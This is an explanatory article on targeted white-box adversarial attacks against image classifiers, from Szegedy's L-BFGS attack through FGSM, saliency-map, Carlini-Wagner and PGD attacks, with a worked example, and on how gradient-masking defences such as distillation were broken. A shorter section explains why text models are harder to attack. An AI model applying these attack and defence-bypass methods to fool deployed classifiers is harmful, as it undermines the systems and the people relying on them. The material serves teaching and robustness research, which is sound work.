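# Targeted adversarial attacks on image classifiers with white-box access, and why text is harder to attack

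## Targeted attacks, white-box access, and the difference between pixels and words

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine learning model get it wrong. In the standard case, a program shifts the colours of a photograph by amounts most people would not notice, and an image classifier that had labelled it correctly now gives it a different label, often one the attacker chose beforehand. Researchers have been able to do this to neural networks since 2013. Text has proved much harder to attack because a word cannot be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel's brightness can, so the methods that work reliably on images are much less effective on sentences. This difference matters for security and for researchers who try to explain a network by building inputs for it.

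### From an input to a label

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, one each for the red, green and blue in every pixel. Researchers usually scale these numbers to between 0 and 1. The network passes them through a series of layers and produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on building images that activate chosen parts of a network, describes the logits as the evidence for each class. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Suppose a network with three classes gives a picture the logits 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for truck. The probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%, and the label is the most probable class, cat.

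The loss measures how poorly the network's output matches a given label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gives that label, so in the example it is 0.17 for cat and 3.17 for truck. Training lowers the loss for the correct labels by adjusting the network's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes. An attacker leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts the image instead.

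The attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input to decide how to adjust the image. The gradient has one entry for every number in the image, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that number increases and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation, which training also uses to compute gradients for the weights, computes all 150,528 entries in one backward pass. If the entry for the red value of some pixel is −0.5, then raising that value by 1/255 lowers the loss by only about 0.002, but the attacker can adjust the other 150,527 values too.

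Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, worked out how such small effects add up. Take a single linear unit, which multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and sums the products. If the weights have average size m, and an attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum rises by εmn. The effect grows in proportion to n, even though each input still changes by only ε. With 150,528 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and steps of 1/255, the sum rises by about 5.9. If that sum were the truck logit, the increase would overturn cat's lead of 3. Random steps of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically shift the sum by about 0.015. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply.

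### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a specific wrong label chosen in advance. In the example, an untargeted attacker raises the loss for "cat" and accepts any wrong label that results, while an attacker who wants "truck" lowers the loss for "truck". Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treat the untargeted attack as strictly weaker. The difficulty of a targeted attack also depends on the target, so they reported results for a random wrong class, the easiest wrong class and the hardest. Success rates for targeted attacks mean little unless the reader knows which of these the researchers used.

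Attackers also differ in what they know. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data. In practice, white-box access usually means having the architecture and the weights, which are enough to compute a gradient. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most send it inputs and read the outputs. NIST calls the cases in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights, gray-box attacks. White-box access is a generous assumption, which NIST justifies as a way to test a system against the worst case. Researchers who study their own model have such access anyway.

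An attacker without the weights can build the attack on a different model and then try it on the real one. If it works there too, the attack transfers. Carlini and Wagner call the white-box assumption realistic partly because someone who can only query a model can train a substitute and attack the substitute. Transfer is common among image classifiers. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that models with different architectures, trained on different subsets of the data, often misclassify the same adversarial example.

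### The size of a change to an image

Without some limit, an attacker could simply swap the cat photograph for a photograph of a truck. The limit is the perturbation budget, usually written ε, and researchers state it in a norm, a rule that turns a whole list of changes into a single size. Carlini and Wagner set out the three in wide use. The L0 norm counts the pixels that differ, by however much. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: square every change, add up the squares and take the root. L-infinity is the largest change to any single number, no matter how many numbers change. The three can disagree badly, as a few changes to a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels show. (That is the format of CIFAR-10, a standard test collection with ten classes.)

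| Change | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colour value of one pixel goes from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| Every colour value moves by 8/255 | 1,024 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| Every colour value moves by 1/255 | 1,024 | 0.22 | 0.004 |

Altering the single pixel is about 32 times as large a change as moving every value by 8/255 when measured by L-infinity, but a smaller change when measured by L0 or L2.

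The most common L-infinity budget is 8/255. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets each value change by up to 8. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) mainly uses 4/255 on medical images, but describes 8/255 as common for natural-image benchmarks such as CIFAR-10.

People can often see a change of that size. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey in which 330 people looked at bird photographs and judged whether each one had been altered. They did poorly on the smallest changes but caught most of the pictures altered by 4/255 and over 80% of those altered by 8/255. They had seen samples beforehand and knew what to look for, so a casual viewer would presumably notice less. Someone who notices an alteration may also still recognise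 the bird.

Attacked pictures can also mislead people, even when the changes stay within the attack's budget. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) had people classify the 2,629 CIFAR-10 pictures that a heavily defended classifier got wrong, either before or after a strong attack. Their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the originals, and the researchers, with some help from GPT-4, judged 727 of the attacked pictures invalid. The 2,629 were the hardest cases from a test set of 10,000.

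The budget is a stand-in for what people perceive, and Carlini and Wagner concede that no norm measures perception perfectly. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe resistance to all changes within the budget as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. The budget is useful because two groups who both use 8/255 can compare their numbers.

### How a sentence becomes numbers

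Before a language model processes a sentence, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often with tens of thousands of entries. Each token corresponds to a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at that token's place and 0 everywhere else. The model has an embedding matrix with one row of numbers per token. Multiplying the one-hot vector by this matrix selects the token's row, called its embedding, which the later layers process.

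Suppose a vocabulary has only four words, and the rows of its embedding matrix are (0.9, 0.1) for "film", (0.8, 0.2) for "movie", (0.1, 0.7) for "good" and (0.2, −0.6) for "dull". The one-hot vector for "movie" is (0, 1, 0, 0). Multiplying it by the matrix adds one times the second row to zero times each of the others, which gives (0.8, 0.2).

In practice, programs look the row up instead of doing the multiplication. The result is the same, but *ADAPT* (2026), a paper on finding prompts that activate chosen features of a language model, points out that only the multiplication has a derivative. With the multiplication, backpropagation can reach the one-hot vectors, where it gives one number for every vocabulary entry at every position in the text. White-box access to a text model therefore does supply a gradient, but the attacker runs into trouble when trying to take a small step along it.

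A small change to an image produces another image. Pixel values are discrete too, since a file can record only 256 levels, but the levels are ordered and close together, so rounding to the nearest one changes very little. Carlini and Wagner made the well-known network Inception v3 misclassify pictures by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel, the smallest change the file format allows. In text, by contrast, a small step from the one-hot vector for "movie" might lead to (0, 0.97, 0.02, 0.01), which is not a token. A small step from its embedding might lead to (0.79, 0.21), which matches no word, so nobody could type it. *PerturbScore* (2023) notes that continuous changes can be made directly to the input in vision, but only to the embeddings in language.

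An attacker can still optimise the embeddings freely and look for matching words afterwards, but *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (2018) warns that the best vectors may not match real words or even lie near them. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) added small adversarial changes to embeddings and then replaced each altered vector with the nearest token. On every task, every position returned to its original token, although the changes had substantially altered the vectors. The paper was not trying to find substitute words, so the result doesn't measure how well a determined attack would do, but it does show how much empty space can surround a token. A larger step will eventually reach another token, but then the whole word changes at once, such as from "film" to "movie" or from "good" to "dull".

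### No agreed budget for text

Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, separate two problems that discrete input creates. Text cannot be changed in arbitrarily small steps, and it is unclear how to measure the distance between two texts. Counting changed letters fails because "the plot is now clear" and "the plot is not clear" differ by a single letter, while a faithful paraphrase may change nearly every letter.

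Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) observe in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different texts are never wholly indistinguishable, so attacks on text need some other standard. They sort the standards in use into four kinds and illustrate a violation of each with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" changes the meaning. "Shall I compares thee" is ungrammatical. A heavily misspelled version exceeds a limit on the number of changed characters. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning, but a reader would suspect tampering. Which standards apply depends on the setting, since a sentence that passes in a small child's homework may stand out in an academic paper. An edit that keeps the meaning can still change the correct label, as when "wherefore" replaces "why" and the task is to tell modern from early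 modern English.

The choice of standard has a large effect on results, so a text attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the constraints it had to meet. Morris and colleagues took TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for synonyms until a classifier makes a mistake, and kept its search procedure but tightened its checks on meaning and grammar to match human judgement. The attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Earlier work had reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than for another attack, GeneticAttack, but GeneticAttack's search method did better when both had to meet the same constraints.

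Later work has not settled how to limit changes to text. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) explains that asking people to judge every altered text is slow and costly, so attacks rely on proxies, such as rules about which replacements they may consider and caps on some computed distance from the original. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) remarked that everyone preferred smaller changes but nobody had studied how much the size of a change affects what readers perceive. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (October 2026) set out its own robustness framework for discrete tokens. Rando and colleagues observe that researchers almost always drop the limit when they study general-purpose language models, because the failures they look for would count as failures whatever the input was.

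### Why explanation research builds inputs

Explanation research, or interpretability, tries to describe what a model does in terms people can understand. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, distinguish local explanations, which concern one output (which words made this review come out as positive?), from global ones, which concern the whole model. One way to get either is to collect inputs that produce some behaviour and see what they share, but shared properties may only accompany the cause. If a neuron is active on reviews that contain the word "best", it may respond to the word or to praise in general, and a researcher can tell which by writing praise without the word. *Feature Visualization* gives separating causes from correlates as a reason to construct images by optimisation. Belinkov and Glass found most analysis of language networks to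 be correlational, and cite a translation system in which a separate classifier could read the tense off the internal vectors about 90% of the time, while the translations themselves had the right tense only 79% of the time. Building an input for a chosen neuron is the same kind of search as a targeted attack, with the neuron's activation in place of a wrong label, and it meets the same difficulty with text because words can't be changed by small amounts. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* tested how much constructed images help people predict which of two patches, when covered, would change a unit's activation more. People were right 68% of the time with constructed images, 66% to 67% with alternatives such as pictures from the dataset, and 60% with no reference images.

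## Targeted attacks on image classifiers, 2013 to 2018

The attack that drew attention to adversarial examples in 2013 was targeted. It needed a lengthy optimisation for every image, and over the next five years researchers found attacks that ran faster, changed fewer pixels or almost never failed. Nearly all of them required white-box access. In *SoK*, a review of what attackers know, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) note that white-box attacks dominated the literature of 2017 and 2018, before interest moved to attackers with less information. The attacks were tested on networks from the 2010s, most of which had no defence, so the success rates do not describe present-day systems.

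### The closest image with the wrong label

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started with an image x and a target label l. They looked for the smallest change r that would make the network f give that label:

minimise ‖r‖₂ such that f(x + r) = l and every value of x + r lies between 0 and 1.

The condition on the label gives an optimiser nothing to follow, because the label stays the same until it suddenly switches. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with the loss for the target label, which changes gradually:

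minimise c·‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), with every value of x + r between 0 and 1.

The constant c sets how heavily distortion is penalised. If c is large, the image barely changes and keeps its label, while if c is small, the network gives the target label but the image may change more than necessary. They reran the minimisation with different values of c to look for the smallest change that produced the target label. Their optimiser, box-constrained L-BFGS, uses the last few gradients to estimate how the loss curves, chooses its steps accordingly, and keeps every pixel value in its permitted range. Since a network's loss is not convex, the result is usually a small change but not necessarily the smallest one.

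For every image tested, on every network studied, the method found a barely visible change that produced an adversarial example. The published examples were randomly chosen photographs that AlexNet, a 2012 network, labelled correctly before the attack and "ostrich" after it. The average change was about 1.7 levels on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

This was a surprise because the networks did well on new photographs. Researchers had assumed that such networks would keep classifying an image correctly after a very small change, and tests with random noise seemed to support this. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels, the networks still labelled about half the digits correctly when noise with a standard deviation of 1 made them hardly readable. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 made the networks misclassify every digit.

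To test whether adversarial examples resulted from overfitting to one set of training images, Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of MNIST. Adversarial examples built for one network caused a 5.9% error rate in the other, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the changes to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise. They suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely rare yet lie close to almost every image, much as every real number has a rational number close to it.

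### One step along the signs

Goodfellow and colleagues disagreed with that picture. On their account adversarial examples fill broad regions, and an attacker only has to move in roughly the right direction. That suggested a much cheaper attack, the fast gradient sign method, which computes a single gradient and changes every value by the whole budget:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, correct label))

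The sign function keeps only whether each entry of the gradient is positive or negative. This version is untargeted. The targeted one uses the loss for the chosen label t and subtracts the step:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, t))

The rule follows from their argument that small changes add up in a nearly linear network. If the score is linear, no other change within the same L-infinity budget raises it more. With 150,528 input values, a mean absolute weight of 0.001 and a budget of 8/255, the score rises by about 4.7. If the score is a class's logit, this increase multiplies the odds of that class by more than 100.

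With a single step and a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%. The budget was large, but MNIST digits are nearly pure black and white, and people could still read them. These attacks were untargeted, but in an appendix the team also tried to produce chosen labels on CIFAR-10, starting from random noise instead of photographs. One gradient step produced the chosen class 75.3% of the time on average, with success rates from 24.7% for "airplane" to 100% for "frog" and "truck". They warned that the method might do worse with more classes, because a step towards one class can accidentally raise the score of another.

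Later measurements complicated the popular linear explanation. Most of these networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they behave as different linear functions in different regions of input space. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computed exactly where these regions begin and end along a line through an image. The line towards the sign method's adversarial example crossed many regions, typically more than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation's basic assumption.

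That refutes strict linearity, but a function made of many short pieces can still be close to a straight line if the slopes are similar. Carlini and Wagner took 1,000 images from each of two datasets, moved gradually from each original to its adversarial version, and found that the target class's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The sum of many small effects therefore still seems a good explanation for why tiny changes suffice, even though a single gradient does not describe the whole path.

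### Changing a few pixels a lot

The sign method changes every pixel slightly. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, did the reverse and changed as few pixels as possible, by as much as they liked. Their attack always has a target. It computes the derivative of every class score F with respect to every pixel, and then works out two numbers for each pixel i:

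a = ∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ, the effect of brightening the pixel on the target class t

b = Σ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ over all other classes j, its total effect on the rest

A pixel is useful if a is positive and b is negative, and its score is then a·|b|. Any other pixel scores zero. The list of scores is called a saliency map. Very few single pixels meet both conditions, so Papernot and colleagues scored pairs, adding the two a values together and the two b values together. In their example, one pixel has a = 5 and b = 0.1, which fails because b is positive, and another has a = −0.5 and b = −6, which fails because a is negative. Together they have a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, so the pair qualifies. The attack sets the best pair to full brightness, recomputes the derivatives and repeats until the network gives the target label or the attack reaches its limit on changed pixels.

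Papernot and colleagues started from 30,000 MNIST digits and tried to turn each into all nine other digits, changing at most 14.5% of the pixels. Of the 270,000 attempts, 97.1% succeeded, and the successful ones changed 32 of the 784 pixels on average. Darkening pixels instead of brightening them worked only 64.7% of the time. The changes are visible as specks, so the researchers also asked people to read the digits. People correctly identified about 95% of the originals and 90% of the altered digits with up to about 14% of the pixels changed.

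The search over pairs limits the attack to small images. An MNIST digit has about 307,000 pairs of pixels. An input image for the Inception v3 network has 268,203 values, or about 36 billion pairs, and Carlini and Wagner could not run the attack on that network.

### Many small steps towards the least likely class

Inception v3 classifies photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, many of them close relatives. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, pointed out that an untargeted attack on such a network may achieve no more than swapping one breed of sled dog for another. They preferred to aim for the class with the lowest probability for the original image, which usually looks nothing like the right one. They also split the single step of the sign method into many:

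xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ − α · sign(∇ₓ loss(xₖ, t)))

Here α is the size of one step, and the attack computes a new gradient at each step. The clip function keeps every value within ε of the original and between 0 and 255, moving any value outside those limits to the nearest permitted one. Kurakin and colleagues changed each value by one level per step. They used 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16, slightly more than it takes to move a value by ε.

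Kurakin and colleagues compared the methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The single-step method cut accuracy by half even at the smallest budgets, but larger budgets barely improved on that until ε passed 32. By then the changes were starting to make the images hard for people to recognize too. The iterative attack that targeted the least likely class removed the correct label from most images at fairly small budgets. The researchers measured how often the classifier lost the correct label, not how often it chose the target class. When they printed and photographed the adversarial images, many were still misclassified, which was an early step towards attacks with physical objects.

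### A loss built from logits

Carlini and Wagner went back to the question of 2013, how to find the smallest change that produces the target label, and rebuilt nearly every part of the answer. They minimised

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′)

where f measures how far the network is from giving the target label. In this version c multiplies f instead of the distance, so a larger c favours success over a small change. They compared seven choices of f and settled on the logit margin:

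f(x′) = max( largest logit of any other class − logit of the target, −κ )

Suppose the logits are 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for truck, and the target is truck. With κ = 0, f is 4 − 1 = 3. It falls to zero when truck's logit matches the highest of the others and stays there if truck's logit rises further, so the optimiser can then shrink the change to the image. A positive κ makes the attack continue until truck's logit is κ above the next highest.

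The margin worked better than cross-entropy, the loss that most earlier attacks had used. Carlini and Wagner attributed this to the difficulty of choosing the constant c. If f depends on the target's probability, it can be almost flat near the original image, where that probability is close to zero, so the optimiser makes progress only if c is enormous. Closer to the target, the gradient becomes far steeper, and the same c makes f outweigh the distance term. The logits change much more evenly, so one value of c can work for the whole search.

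Pixel values also have to stay between 0 and 1. Clipping after every step interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Carlini and Wagner avoided clipping by writing each pixel value as

x′ᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

and optimising wᵢ. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so any wᵢ gives a valid pixel: 0 gives 0.5, and 3 gives about 0.998.

The last part is the search for c. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, while above 1 it always succeeded but changed the image more than necessary. The best value was usually the smallest one that worked. They found it by binary search, which repeatedly narrows the range between a value that fails and a value that succeeds. When comparing the choices of f, they ran 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 optimisation steps in each, compared with a single step for the sign method. Even so, no attack took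 more than a few minutes per image.

Their changes to the images were so small that rounding pixel values to whole numbers could weaken an attack, which had rarely been a problem for earlier attacks. When this happened, they restored the attack by adjusting one pixel value at a time, which never failed.

They built versions for the other two norms, L0 and L-infinity, from the same parts. For L0, which counts the changed pixels, they ran the L2 attack, froze the pixel that had contributed least and repeated until the attack failed. For L-infinity, penalising only the largest change made the optimiser swing back and forth between two pixels, so they penalised every change above a threshold and gradually lowered it.

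### Success rates in 2016

Carlini and Wagner tested these attacks on an MNIST network with 99.5% accuracy, a CIFAR-10 network with 80% accuracy and Inception v3. They used the first 1,000 test images of the two small datasets and 1,000 ImageNet images that Inception v3 had classified correctly. To save time on ImageNet, they sampled 100 of the 1,000 classes to estimate the easiest and hardest targets. All three of their attacks succeeded on every image in every dataset, for easy, random and hard targets. Earlier methods fell well short on ImageNet. Each cell in the table of ImageNet results gives the average change in successful attacks, followed by the success rate. DeepFool is an untargeted attack from 2015.

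| Attack and norm | Any wrong label | Random target | Least likely target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, L0 | 48 pixels, 100% | 410 pixels, 100% | 5,200 pixels, 100% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 0.32, 100% | 0.96, 100% | 2.22, 100% |
| DeepFool, L2 | 0.91, 100% | none | none |
| Carlini and Wagner, L-infinity | 0.004, 100% | 0.006, 100% | 0.01, 100% |
| Iterative sign method, L-infinity | 0.004, 100% | 0.01, 99% | 0.03, 98% |
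| One-step sign method, L-infinity | 0.004, 100% | 0.064, 2% | 0% |

An attack counted as successful here regardless of how much it changed the image, so a 100% success rate means little without the size of the change. The changes were small, though. The L-infinity attack reached even the least likely class with an average change of 0.01, or between two and three levels out of 255. The iterative sign method came close to that with a far simpler procedure, and the one-step method did worse because it took only a single step.

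A stronger attack can also reveal less about the network. Papernot and colleagues started from a black image and brightened pixels until their network classified it as a chosen digit, and for 0, 2, 3 and 5 the result looked like that digit. Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their own attacks, which needed smaller changes, and none of the results was recognisable as the chosen digit.

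### Defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner were targeting a defence called defensive distillation. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) had reported in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* that it cut the success of attacks on one network from 95% to under 0.5%. The defender trains a network whose softmax divides every logit by a constant T, the temperature, before computing probabilities. A high temperature spreads the probabilities out. The defender then trains a second network of the same size, at the same temperature, to reproduce the first network's probabilities, and deploys it with T set back to 1.

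To produce confident answers despite the division by T, the second network learns logits about T times larger than usual, and they stay large when T returns to 1. If T is 100, logits of 4, 2 and 1 for cat, dog and truck become 400, 200 and 100. The probability of dog is then about e⁻²⁰⁰, which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The gradient also rounds to zero, so an attack that follows it can't determine how to change the image, even though the network is no more stable than before.

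The remedy was to avoid the saturated softmax. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) modified a standard attack by shrinking the logits again before applying softmax and making two other small changes. The modified attack reached its target on 96.4% of MNIST images while changing 4.7% of the pixels. Their logit-margin attacks, which don't use the softmax, succeeded on 100% of images on distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Distillation raised the average L2 change for a random target from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 change nearly doubled, but spread evenly over an image it is still under three of 256 levels per value. Varying the temperature from 1 to 100 on MNIST did not change the distance to the nearest adversarial example they could find.

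They also defeated the defence without using its gradients. They built adversarial examples on an ordinary network, set κ high so that the target class scored well above the others, and ran the images through the distilled network. With κ at 40, nearly all of them transferred. Between two ordinary networks, a κ of about 20 was enough.

### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used an attack much like Kurakin's. It is called projected gradient descent (PGD), after the general optimisation method of taking a gradient step and then projecting the result back onto the nearest permitted point. For an L-infinity budget, projecting means clipping. The main addition was to start from a random point within the budget and, if necessary, to try several. The paper gives an untargeted update, which becomes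 targeted when combined with the minus sign from Kurakin's attack. For an image x with values between 0 and 1, a target t, a budget ε and a step size α, the targeted attack runs as follows.

1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to every value of x, and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1. This is x₀.
2. Compute the gradient g of loss(xₖ, t) with respect to the input.
3. Step against its sign: z = xₖ − α · sign(g).
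4. Clip every value i: xₖ₊₁,ᵢ = min(1, xᵢ + ε, max(0, xᵢ − ε, zᵢ)).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the network gives the label t or the allotted steps run out. After a failure, start again from another random point.

A classifier with three inputs is small enough to attack by hand. Let its logits be

cat = 5 − 10x₁ + 4x₃

dog = 4 − 6x₃

truck = 10x₁ + 10x₂ − 14.7

The image (0.50, 0.97, 0.50) has the logits 2, 1 and 0 and the label cat. The target is truck, the budget is 0.10 and the step size is 0.06. To keep the sums short, the attack starts from the image itself instead of a random point.

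Softmax gives probabilities of 0.665 for cat, 0.245 for dog and 0.090 for truck. With cross-entropy, the gradient for each input is the probability-weighted average of the three classes' weights on that input, minus truck's weight. For x₁ that is 0.665 × (−10) + 0.245 × 0 + 0.090 × 10 − 10 = −15.75. The same calculation gives −9.10 for x₂ and 1.19 for x₃. The attack moves each input 0.06 against the sign of its gradient, raising x₁ and x₂ and lowering x₃, which gives (0.56, 1.03, 0.44). Pixel values cannot exceed 1, so clipping reduces x₂ to 1.00.

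The label is now dog, because lowering x₃ made cat less likely but dog more likely. The probabilities are now 0.334, 0.408 and 0.258, and the new gradient is (−10.77, −7.42, −1.11). The sign for x₃ has flipped because dog is now more likely than cat. The second step gives (0.62, 1.06, 0.50). Clipping reduces x₁ to 0.60, the edge of the budget, and x₂ to 1.00.

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Cat | Dog | Truck | Label |
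|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | cat |
| After step 1 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 1.16 | 1.36 | 0.90 | dog |
| After step 2 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.30 | truck |

The one-step sign method would have used the whole budget in the first direction and reached (0.60, 1.00, 0.40), where the logits are 0.6, 1.6 and 1.3 and the label is dog.

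Real attacks use the same operations with more values and more steps. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 levels, steps of 2 levels and either 7 or 20 steps. To test whether the starting point matters, they also ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended far apart, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD.

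Their results on a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples fit the conjecture. The network's accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered images, 56.1% after a one-step attack, 45.8% after 20 steps of PGD, and 46.8% after 30 steps of PGD minimising Carlini and Wagner's loss. The evidence came from small images and one kind of defence. From 2018 onwards, researchers tried PGD and its successors on many other defences.

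### Why a chosen label costs more

Part of the reason is simply that an untargeted attacker can take whichever wrong label is nearest. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, built their attack on this freedom. As Carlini and Wagner describe it, DeepFool treats the network as linear, works out the shortest way to a wrong label, moves there and repeats the calculation, because the network is not really linear. In a linear classifier with weights w and logits z, the L2 distance from the current class c to the point where class j draws level is

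(z_c − z_j) / ‖w_c − w_j‖₂

and the untargeted attacker takes the smallest of these distances over all j. The distance to any particular class can equal the smallest but never be less.

A targeted attack must also raise the target class's score above that of every other class at once. In the toy classifier, a budget just over 0.05 is enough to turn cat into dog. Turning cat into truck takes just over 0.081, because truck must score higher than both cat and dog, and the changes to x₃ that weaken one of them strengthen the other. The number of steps matters for the same reason. The first gradient mostly reflects how the target compares with the original class, and the attacker must take a step and recompute the gradient to find which class to overcome next. On ImageNet, with 999 other classes, the one-step sign method always produced some wrong label but reached a random target only 2% of the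 time, while the iterative version reached it 99% of the time.

The extra change needed to reach a chosen class varies a great deal with the task. In Carlini and Wagner's L2 results, the hardest target needed about 1.9 times as large a change as the easiest on MNIST, and about seven times as large on ImageNet. ImageNet's larger number of classes probably explains much of the difference, since it makes the easiest target closer and the hardest farther away, but the networks and images differed too.

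The starting image also affects how hard an attack is. Papernot and colleagues found that 1 and 7 were hard digits to produce and that 0, 2 and 8 were hard to start from. They followed the probabilities during the attack and found that difficult pairs of starting and target digits needed more changes than other pairs to get away from the original digit, but about the same number to reach the target after that. Some of a target's apparent difficulty therefore comes from the network's confidence in the original label.

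Choosing a target class can help even an attacker who would accept any error. Carlini and Wagner describe the untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate substitute for attacking every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original image. Mądry and colleagues found a small advantage for targeting on an MNIST network trained to resist attack. With 40 steps and a single start, untargeted PGD reduced the network's accuracy to 93.2%, and a targeted version reduced it to 92.7%.

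## Attacks on defended image classifiers, 2018 to 2026

With white-box access, targeted attacks on ordinary image classifiers have succeeded almost every time since 2016. Classifiers built to resist attack are harder to fool. Against the best of them, the standard test attack causes a wrong label on about one in five of the images the classifier would otherwise get right, and it must produce a particular label chosen in advance even less often. Many defences were much weaker than their papers reported, often because they denied the attacker a useful gradient without making the classifier more stable. Researchers needed better attacks to distinguish these defences from ones that did make the classifier more stable.

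### Defences that only spoil the gradient

Defensive distillation was an early case of gradient masking, in which a defence removes the useful gradient but not the adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were claimed to withstand white-box attacks, but seven relied on gradient masking.

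Some of these defences contained an operation with no usable derivative. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classification. Both 0.52 and 0.53 become 0.5, so the derivative is zero and backpropagation gives the attacker no useful gradient. Because rounding barely changes the image, the attacker can apply it as usual on the forward pass and, on the backward pass, treat it as if it had left every value unchanged, with a derivative of 1. For more complicated operations, the attacker substitutes a smooth function that behaves similarly. Athalye and colleagues called this backward pass differentiable approximation. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps. The original operation has to stay on the forward pass. When they used the smooth function in both directions, the attack failed completely against one defence and became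 many times less effective against another.

Other defences transformed each image at random before classifying it. A gradient computed for one random transformation may be useless for the next, so the attacker averages the gradients over many transformations at every step. Some defences passed the image through a long optimisation loop, whose many repetitions made the gradient shrink to nothing or grow out of control. The attacker can avoid differentiating the loop by searching over a different variable and using a differentiable function to turn it into images the loop would leave unchanged.

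These methods broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially, within the original papers' budgets. Without the adversarial training that some papers had added, accuracy fell to between 0% and 9% on the six and to 55% on the seventh. Athalye and colleagues used targeted attacks with randomly chosen targets on the two ImageNet defences, reducing accuracy to 0% on both.

The two defences that did not rely on masking both used adversarial training, which attacks the network throughout training and teaches it to classify the results correctly. In the version by Mądry and colleagues, training looks for the weights θ that minimise

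average over training images of [ max over changes δ within the budget of loss(x + δ, correct label) ]

Adversarial training uses PGD to approximate the allowed change to each image that most increases the loss, then trains the network to lower the loss on the changed image. A network trained this way still kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, about what its designers had reported. Training against changes measured in the L-infinity norm gives only limited protection against changes measured in other norms.

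Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a defence may be masking its gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- Random sampling within the budget turns up adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A much larger budget does not raise the success rate.
- An attack with no budget at all still fails on some images.

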